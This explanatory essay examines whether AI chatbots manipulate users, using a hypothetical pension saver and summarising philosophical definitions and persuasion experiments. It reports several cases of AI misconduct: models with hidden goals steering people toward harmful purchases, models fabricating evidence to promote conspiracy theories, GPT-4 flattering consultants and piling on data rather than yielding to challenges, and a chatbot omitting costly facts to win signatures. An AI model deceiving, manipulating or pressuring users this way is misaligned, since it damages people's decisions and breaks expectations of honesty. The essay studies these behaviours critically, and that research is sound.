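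Breakey does accept some excuses. A speaker with only a few minutes may have to stick to the most important points, but that excuse hardly applies to a chatbot with room for thirty claims. People also expect one-sided arguments from lawyers and salespeople, so the fund could warn Ruth by clearly labelling its chatbot as a sales tool. If it called the chatbot a pensions guide, she would have much less reason to be on her guard.

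However, neither version of Ruth's chat is rational manipulation. The ordinary chatbot had no information about the contributions her employer would stop paying, and the fund's software left them out, but not because anyone feared they would mislead her. Ruth still knows no more than she would if the adviser had left them out on purpose.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Even human manipulators don't always intend to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and seem designed to, but Joan isn't aware of wanting that. Marcia Baron thinks that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough for manipulation.

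McKenna looks to the intentions of whoever deploys an AI system because he treats AI as a persuasive technology, like radio or television, and a radio has no intentions to examine. This partly fits the fund's chatbot, because the fund intended to get signatures. But it didn't intend to hide the contributions, and on this view a company could escape blame for almost anything by never reading what its system writes. Baron's idea would cover such a company, because not reading the replies is the sort of recklessness she has in mind. It would apply less easily to the makers of the ordinary chatbot, who weren't trying to get Ruth to do anything.

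Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines AI manipulation by its effect, without requiring intention. He points out that even if AI systems have intentions, it is very hard to tell what they are, and that a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. On his definition, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions.

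Ruth would presumably have left her pension where it was if she had been able to read the scheme's rules and think for a few weeks. Both chatbots therefore manipulated her in Tarsney's sense, even if every claim they made was true.

He deliberately appeals to what people would endorse, not to what is actually good for them. Otherwise, an AI system could hide a vaccine's side effects or exaggerate the benefits of exercise without counting as deceptive or manipulative, because it had led people to the right conclusion. He also wants conditions that researchers could roughly create. For example, they could give a few hundred savers the full rules of their schemes and a month to think, then see how many still wanted to move. But people like Ruth might have all the information and still not understand it.

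This is a much stricter standard than people apply to each other. People accept it when a lawyer professes more confidence in a client than she feels, or when a car maker advertises its own safety award without mentioning a rival's better one. Tarsney thinks people can tolerate this because they expect it, and because no human is clever enough, compared with everyone else, to gain much from mild deception. AI systems can produce a far greater volume of persuasive material, may become much better at persuasion, and may win the sort of trust that drivers place in a navigation app. Tarsney says he trusts his app blindly, and points out that it could easily route him past particular billboards. A strict rule may also be easier to enforce on machines, since they are less burdensome to monitor and have a weaker claim to a right to lie.

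Because Tarsney's definition ignores intentions, it can count innocent mistakes as manipulation. If the fund raised its charges this morning and the ordinary chatbot gave Ruth yesterday's figure, it may have manipulated her. That sounds odd as an accusation but reasonable as a safety standard, just as a contaminated medicine is unsafe whether or not anyone is to blame. The definition also misses cases that other accounts include. Under it, the man who spent two months preparing a lie wasn't manipulating anybody, and neither is someone who uses a guilt trip to push Ruth into a choice she would have endorsed anyway.

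El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, also leave intention out of their definitions of AI outputs, but they classify outputs by how they persuade rather than by their outcomes. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The process of manipulation can therefore be harmful even when the outcome is good.

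Under these definitions, Ruth's chats look mixed. Most of the claims were relevant facts, but about six misrepresented something. El-Sayed and colleagues expect such mixtures, and describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. The missing contributions are harder to classify, because leaving out a fact isn't obviously misrepresentation.

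People who audit AI systems also have a practical reason to ignore intentions. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for such audits, defines deception without reference to intent because a transcript doesn't reveal it. Auditors compare what a system conveyed with documents they treat as true, and look for statements that contradict those documents or go beyond what they support. An auditor with the rules of Ruth's scheme could easily catch a misstated charge. To catch the omission, the auditor would probably have to show that the chat gave the impression that moving would cost her nothing.

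### Whether giving arguments is respectful enough

This may seem an unfair judgment of a chatbot that persuaded by giving reasons, as philosophers usually recommend. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who says the standard view in her field has been that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people by appealing to their ability to reason.

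This defence still has force when the listener can't verify the arguments. Telling Ruth that the fund charges 0.4%, rather than giving her only a conclusion, gives her something to look up or ask about. Refusing to give her arguments because she isn't an expert would be condescending. And if giving people reasons they can't check were manipulation, doctors, mechanics and climate scientists would routinely be manipulating the public.

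But the defence assumes that the speaker offers the arguments as reasons, so it fits an ordinary chatbot better than the fund's chatbot, which used Ruth's ability to reason as a way of getting her signature.

Some philosophers also doubt that rational persuasion is always respectful. Breakey quotes George Tsai, who argues that in some decisions it matters that the choice is "one's own" as well as right. McKenna cites Tsai among those who worry that an argument's force can't always be separated from the power of the person making it. Ruth might give in to thirty arguments because she can't answer them, even if they don't convince her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who is entitled to make her own decision and has made it clear that she doesn't want them. The persuader doesn't seem to be manipulating her, but he is still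 trying too hard to influence her. If Ruth had asked only what the fund charged, a thirty-point case for moving would have been intrusive even if it were flawless.

### Where the accounts divide

None of these accounts classifies persuasion as manipulation merely because the person can't check the claims. Most of them do classify a third version of the chat as manipulation. In that version, a manager at the fund knows that the transfer would be a mistake for Ruth and removes the contributions so that she won't find out. This involves hidden influence, trickery and indifference to her reasons, and it leads her away from the choice she would make if she knew the facts. The accounts differ on the two original versions.

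| Account | Ordinary chatbot | Fund's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Probably not | Yes, if the way the software chose the replies counts |
| Trickery | No | No |
| Pressure | No | No |
| Indifference | Unclear | Yes |
| Rational manipulation | No | No |
| Tarsney's standard | Yes | Yes |
| El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions | In part | In part |

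The main disagreement is about whether it matters why Ruth received these thirty claims and not others. Tarsney, like El-Sayed and colleagues, has to treat the two chats alike, because the words and their effect on Ruth are the same. Klenk can treat them differently because he asks how the words were selected. So can Susser and his co-authors, if the selection is part of what has to be hidden for influence to be manipulative. Noggle and Breakey also consider more than the words, but they look for a person who meant to mislead Ruth or keep something from her, and there is no such person in either chat.

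Klenk's question seems right for deciding whether the fund treated Ruth badly, since it set out to get her signature and didn't care how. Tarsney's seems better for deciding whether a chatbot is safe for people like her to use, because she loses the same £1,600 a year whether or not the fund cared how it persuaded her. Ruth can't answer either question from the chat alone. She would need to know who runs the chatbot and what they optimised it to do to answer Klenk's, and the fact the chatbot left out to answer Tarsney's.

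## Whether appeals other than argument do the persuading

Suppose someone could rerun Ruth's chat and change one thing each time. The chatbot might make ten claims instead of thirty, drop its friendly tone, or add that the fund closes to new savers on Friday. If evidence persuades her, making fewer claims should weaken the effect, while the tone and the deadline should hardly matter. If she goes by cues, making fewer claims should also weaken the effect, but so should anything else that makes the case look less impressive. If she defers to a speaker she trusts, the chatbot's manner should matter more than the number of claims, and the deadline might put her off by making the chatbot sound like a salesman. If she tends to give in to pressure, the deadline should make her more likely to sign, whether or not it convinces her that moving is right.

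Most experiments on AI persuasion change several of these factors at once, so their results can rule out some explanations but can't show which of the remaining ones is correct.

### Matching AI systems against skilled persuaders

In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about one of ten British policy proposals, and the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In these political conversations, the AI systems were instructed to rely on facts and evidence, and they were more persuasive than every group of humans.

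| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
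| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants to compete against AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that every group argued for, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, nobody matched the AI average of 13.9 points. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9.

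These conversations also provide some evidence about warmth. In 71% of those with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and people who are good at telling stories presumably told more of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if the same person switched approaches.

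### Slowing the AI down

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they had been making about three. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

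Hackenburg and colleagues then tried limiting the AI's message length and speed instead. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. With the limits, the AI's messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

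The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On scales from 0 to 100, people's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points and of how enjoyable it was by 6.4, while they rated it 7.5 points more human. If the AI's advantage had come from warmth, one would expect the ratings of warmth to have fallen the most.

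Still, people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who hadn't changed her mind may have called the arguments weak for that reason. The limit also did more than remove claims. Long replies that arrive instantly may leave people less opportunity to think of objections, which would make speed a kind of pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that if people had thought less carefully, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, and it did not.

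By a rough calculation from the average messages, the limited AI wrote less than a fifth as many words as the unlimited version and made a third as many claims, yet it retained about 70% of the persuasive effect. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI, though they made only four or five claims per conversation to its twelve and had fewer exchanges. They may have picked better claims, or they may have persuaded people partly by other means. So the AI's advantage over humans could come from the number of claims it makes, even if much of the persuasion in any conversation comes from something else.

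### Three ways that more claims could persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 conditions, which included different groups of humans and versions of the AI. It accounted for about as much of the variation among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone. The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

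A confident tone doesn't explain the AI's lead either. The AI used fewer words of strong conviction, such as "absolutely", than the humans did. It also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all such words did not reduce its lead.

The 89% figure describes averages for whole conditions, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims accounts for 89% of why any one person changes her mind. As in the 2025 experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An AI model that can recall many facts about housing policy may also be better at choosing the relevant ones.

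Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people more. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular listener finds most convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

All three explanations can predict similar results. Suppose that each claim has a 10% chance of settling the one doubt holding a listener back, and that settling it moves her 14 points. Twelve claims would settle it 72% of the time and thirty-seven claims 98% of the time, for average effects of about 10 and 13.7 points. The actual effects were about 9.7 points for the limited AI and 13.8 for the unlimited one. But the figures fit equally well if every claim counts and later ones add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Each doubling of the number of claims would then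 add about 2.6 points. The cue explanation also fits, because people would probably notice the difference between three claims and twelve more than that between twenty-eight and thirty-seven.

Asking Ruth wouldn't settle which explanation applied to her, because she would probably mention the charges even if the length of the list had impressed her.

If each claim adds to the persuasive effect, or if one of them answers a real doubt, listeners are responding to what the claims say, as the evidence view holds. Only the third explanation makes the content unimportant. However, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the claims listeners respond to may be false.

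### Getting people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a further experiment with 2,888 people to see whether AI could also get them to give money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, competed with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

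The AI was instructed to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. But when people rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, including stirring emotions and making people expect to regret not giving. Its lead was largest for helping people form a definite plan to give (15.0 points), followed by leading them from small commitments to bigger ones (12.6) and giving information about what a donation achieves (10.3).

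This could mean that the AI used emotional and commitment tactics without being told to, and that they worked. But as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people who had decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation more highly. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. To find out which of these raised the money, the researchers would have needed versions of the AI that used some of the tactics and not others.

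Facts may matter less for actions than for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which information-dense conversations, the kind that changes political attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. Someone can become convinced that a petition is right and never sign it. Ruth might agree with all thirty claims and leave her pension alone for years, but if the chatbot offers to fill in the form with her now, she may sign it without becoming any more certain that she should.

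### Instructing an AI to manipulate people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) varied the use of manipulative tactics more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to steer them towards a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. Others talked with a version that also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate them and had to avoid misinformation and deception. A control group read one-sided information cards.

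The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The investment task was a simple version of Ruth's decision. People divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a stable fund and a risky one, talked with an AI that secretly favoured one of them, and divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, believing that the bonus might double or halve.

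The researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. Another AI model, whose judgements they had compared with human ones, detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions did better than the cards, but the manipulative version was no better than the other at changing people's minds about policy or getting them to agree to sign a petition.

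The results on the other subjects were less consistent. In the investment task, the manipulative version more often strengthened people's existing preferences, but it was no better than the other version at making them switch funds or stake their bonus. In the health task, it was better than both the other version and the cards at making people switch supplements, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model dull on health, where people rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

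Manipulative tactics sometimes helped, but using them three times as often did not reliably persuade more people. An AI that uses a sentence to stir fear may have one less sentence for information, and the two effects could cancel out. Even when the manipulative version had an advantage, it isn't clear that the tactics caused it, because the other version had stricter instructions about honesty.

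People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people or made the user doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much larger effects in an experiment with 233 people. Each person considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one over the buyer's budget, and one with a low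 initial price but expensive subscription fees. People rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten messages with a version of GPT-4o.

One version of the AI system tried to help the person. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

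In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time after talking with the helpful version, 42.3% with the version that had only the hidden target, and 41.5% with the version that also had the list. These figures include switches from one harmful option to another. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative version. With the helpful version, it was 28.3% according to the paper's results section but 35.8% according to its abstract.

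The version without the list of psychological tactics could still invent its own, because it was also told to think about the person's emotions and the weaknesses of their personality before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a hidden goal is enough and that tactics add nothing. The helpful version also differed from the others in both what it recommended and how. The experiment does show that many people follow a chatbot's advice towards a bad option, which they might do because they believe its claims, because the case looks good or because they trust it.

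It hardly tested the kind of pressure a deadline would put on Ruth. In purchase advice, the version with the list used guilt in only 2.4% of its replies and urgency in 3.0%. It much more often tried to make the person feel good (29.8%) or diverted attention (23.1%).

When an AI uses tactics openly, people may also trust it less. In their comments on the purchases, 28.9% of people who had talked with the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked with the version without it. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Even so, more than three-quarters of people in each group called the AI helpful.

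### Challenging the answer

The experiments so far measured whether people changed their minds. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of how an AI responds when people push back. Researchers including Kate Kellogg of MIT followed 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to decide which of an imaginary company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies when the consultants questioned its answers.

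When a consultant first challenged its conclusion, the AI responded with more statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, thinks that users may accept an answer because the AI has persuaded them or worn them down.

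This would be a serious problem for Ruth, whose best chance of finding the missing fact is to keep asking questions. It also makes argument harder to distinguish from pressure, because the AI first insisted by supplying more data. A user who asks whether one figure is right and receives twelve more has more to check than before.

Walsh doesn't report how often this changed a consultant's mind, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the flattery persuaded them any more than the statistics did. The size of the study is also uncertain. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, and perhaps only 72 of them tried to check the AI's answers.

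Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He says a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. If several brands were reasonable choices, an AI that stood by its answer wasn't necessarily resisting correction. His doubt about the task applies less to the apologies and flattery, which gave the consultants no reason to prefer one brand to another.

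### An experiment to separate argument from cue

Researchers could repeat the same fact in different words to test whether people weigh claims or count them. For example, an AI system might tell Ruth that the fund charges 0.4% instead of 0.9%, that it costs less than half as much, and that she would save £300 a year. These three claims give her only one reason to switch to it.

An experiment could compare three versions of a chatbot that write equally long replies in the same tone. The first gives ten facts once each and fills the remaining space with neutral background. The second gives the same ten facts three times each in different words, making thirty claims, and the third gives thirty different facts. People who weigh claims should respond to the second version much as they do to the first, because it tells them nothing more, while people who count claims should respond to it as they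 do to the third. An AI model could write all three versions. Argyle et al. (2025) have already used GPT-4 to vary the approach to persuasion in conversations about immigration and education, and they argue that such models can vary arguments while keeping tone, style and format consistent.

The same experiment could test whether longer lists work because they are more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Before the chat, all participants would say what worries them most about the decision. For a random half of the ten-fact group, one of the ten facts would answer that worry. If this is why longer lists work, that half should change their views almost as much as the people who hear thirty facts.

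Repetition could also help someone like Ruth understand a point she missed the first time, and the result would look as if she had been counting claims. To allow for this, the researchers could first show half of each group that the chatbot can produce thirty claims on either side of an unrelated question. That should make the number of claims less impressive without making any claim harder to understand. If the repeated facts then lost their advantage over the ten, people had probably been counting.

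The experiment would need fewer people than took part in the 2026 experiments. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, going from ten claims to thirty should add about four. Assuming people's final ratings typically vary by about 20 points after adjustment for their starting opinions, 400 people in each of the three main groups would give the researchers a good chance of detecting that difference. If people partly weigh claims and partly count them, the difference might be only half as large, and the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 4,500 in all.

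## Whether listeners can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones

People who weigh an AI system's claims, instead of counting them, may still be unable to tell which are true. Ruth could think just as hard about a wrong figure for the fund's charges as about the right one. If listeners usually notice mistakes like this, persuaders who rely on evidence will do better when the evidence is real. Otherwise, invented facts will persuade listeners as well as real ones.

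There is a truth advantage if people are easier to persuade of true conclusions than of false ones. It could arise because listeners spot false claims and discount them, or because true conclusions have more and better evidence to support them. The second explanation doesn't require listeners to detect anything, but it no longer holds if the persuader is free to make evidence up.

If people judge claims by surface cues, there is little reason to expect true claims to persuade them more than false ones, because thirty false claims can look exactly like thirty true ones. If people instead defer to speakers they trust, true claims will be more persuasive only if people trust accurate speakers more. That depends on how well their epistemic vigilance, the ability to spot unreliable sources and claims, works on chatbots.

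### Arguing for and against the same theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could take part. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence for its side. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

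Recruiting people who were unsure makes the comparison fairer, because firm believers and firm sceptics have little room to move further in the direction they already lean. The two groups also differ psychologically, so an experiment that tried to persuade sceptics to believe and believers to doubt would be comparing different kinds of people.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all the safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, with no control group, but earlier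 experiments of this kind found almost no change after a chat about something unrelated.

One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99.

In the second experiment, 22.8% of the claims the AI used to support a theory were false, compared with 4.5% of those it used to debunk one. This fivefold difference had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds. The fourth experiment, which used newer models, is an even harder test of the idea that people screen out false claims.

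| Model | Rise in belief when promoting, in points | Fall in belief when debunking, in points | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

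More than four-fifths of Grok 4's claims were false when it promoted the theories, yet it was about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. This suggests that listeners gave false claims some weight. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit better with the idea that listeners discount false claims. It made the most false claims, was the least persuasive of the three newer models when promoting theories, and did much better when debunking them. But the three models differ in many other ways, and Grok's claims were nearly as inaccurate as Gemini's.

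People also thought well of the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they gave the promoting AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, against 5.14 for the debunking AI. They rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and thought the two were about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one.

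The second experiment had similar results, except that the difference in trust was not quite significant. Costello and colleagues also report that people rated the debunking AI higher in the pooled data from all four experiments, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The researchers suggest that people found the misleading AI more agreeable because they had chosen theories they half believed, which the debunking AI had to contradict. The misleading AI may have seemed more informative because arguments for a conspiracy theory are more surprising than the official account. The ratings could therefore reflect real features of the conversation without showing which AI was accurate. Trust in AI didn't help people tell the two apart either, since those who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded by both.

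### Signs of a truth advantage

Individual shifts in the first experiment differed in size in a way the averages don't show. When the AI debunked a theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more toward the AI's position, compared with 7% when it promoted one. Promotion more often caused small shifts, so many people came away thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly abandon it. Large shifts were again more common with debunking in the fourth experiment.

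Perhaps people need better evidence to change their minds completely, and only accurate claims can provide it. But part of the difference may come from where people started. Average belief in the first experiment was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, so more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. The researchers also noticed the difference only after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test.

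The difference between debunking and promotion was clearest in what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had a much smaller effect, with support in posts rising by 8.8 points for Claude and 8.5 for Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini caused no detectable change.

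Debunking had the greater effect on posts even among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, listeners may have doubts that a question about belief doesn't detect.

However, people may hesitate to post about a conspiracy theory because it would make them look odd, even if they have noticed nothing wrong with the evidence. Ruth, though, could repeat a wrong figure for pension charges to her colleagues at the garden centre without anyone thinking less of her.

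### Whether false claims cost a persuader anything

In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's overall suspicion that a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the speaker's accuracy. After the conversation, the researchers asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion.

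Accurate and inaccurate claims were also equally associated with people's sense that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. People had plenty of opportunity to notice a difference in accuracy, because some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so.

The three results are only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the accuracy of the claims. The strength of an argument, for instance, could affect both accuracy and persuasion, since a persuader with a strong argument may have less need to exaggerate. The researchers also used an automated fact-checker, and any mistakes it made would tend to hide a real connection between accuracy and suspicion. But if people were good at detecting inaccuracy, some sign of it should have appeared in at least one of the three results.

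AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures don't show whether knowing more made people harder for AI to persuade, because they measure only the difference between AI and humans. If humans had moved both groups by 7 points, AI would have moved the less informed by 14.0 points and the better informed by 12.4. But AI might instead have moved both groups by 14 points, while humans moved the less informed by 7 and the better informed by 8.6. In that case, knowledge would have made people more responsive to humans and no more resistant to AI.

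The comparison also doesn't separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether better-informed people were rejecting errors. They may just have heard more of the AI's facts before.

If false claims do little to weaken a persuader's influence, anything that makes an AI more persuasive could also make it less accurate without its listeners objecting. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues repeatedly found that greater persuasiveness went with lower accuracy. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made it more persuasive, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The accuracy of GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

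Other changes had similar results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Choosing replies with the model trained to predict persuasion made open-source models more persuasive but 2.2 percentage points less accurate. By contrast, training the open-source models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

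Listeners heard more true claims even though accuracy fell, because the instruction to use facts also raised GPT-4o's output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. At the accuracy rates above, listeners went from hearing at most 8 true claims and 2 false ones to hearing roughly 16 true and 10 false. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they remembered and acted on.

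Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

The falsehoods could be making the AI more persuasive, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims, since an AI asked for 25 facts may have to go beyond the ones it knows well. To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It became slightly less persuasive, though not significantly so. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. These results fit the by-product explanation, but the instruction to fabricate was a weak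 test because it increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims therefore don't seem to be more persuasive than accurate ones, or much less persuasive. A company that trains a chatbot to get signatures would have no reason to remove the false claims if it cared only about signatures.

### Questions with right answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, and people in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts of future events, and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during each question with either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned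 the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not help them, and they weren't allowed to search the web, so they had to judge it by what they already knew.

| Who gave advice | Correct answers when advised to choose the right answer | Correct answers when advised to choose the wrong answer |
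|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from Claude raised that by about 12 percentage points, and deceptive advice lowered it by about 15. Paying people for correct answers didn't protect them from being misled. The more persuasive adviser had a larger effect on accuracy, whether its advice was honest or deceptive.

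People still got 55% of questions right when Claude deceived them, but this doesn't show that they saw through the deception more often than not, because many of them would have known the answer anyway. If people know the answers to 40 of every 100 questions and guess the other 60, they will get about 70 right on their own, as they did. If they also never give up an answer they know, they must get 42 of the 60 guesses right to reach 82 with an honest adviser, which means following its advice on 70% of them. To get only 55 right with a deceptive adviser, they must get just 15 of the guesses right, which means following its advice on 75% of them.

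The real quiz won't have divided so neatly into questions people knew and questions they guessed, but the calculation shows that people could get these scores without detecting any lies. Bad advice wouldn't mislead them on questions they could already answer, and they would be about equally likely to follow good and bad advice on the rest, which are the kind Ruth needs advice on.

People showed some evidence of learning. Over the ten questions, they became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Their willingness to follow it towards right answers didn't fall significantly. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 had similar results, but people did not become any warier of human persuaders.

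Liu and colleagues think people discounted the AI's advice once they had caught it making a mistake. When someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Someone who knows enough to catch one mistake can use that mistake to judge the adviser on other questions, as Ruth could by comparing the chatbot's figures with her payslip.

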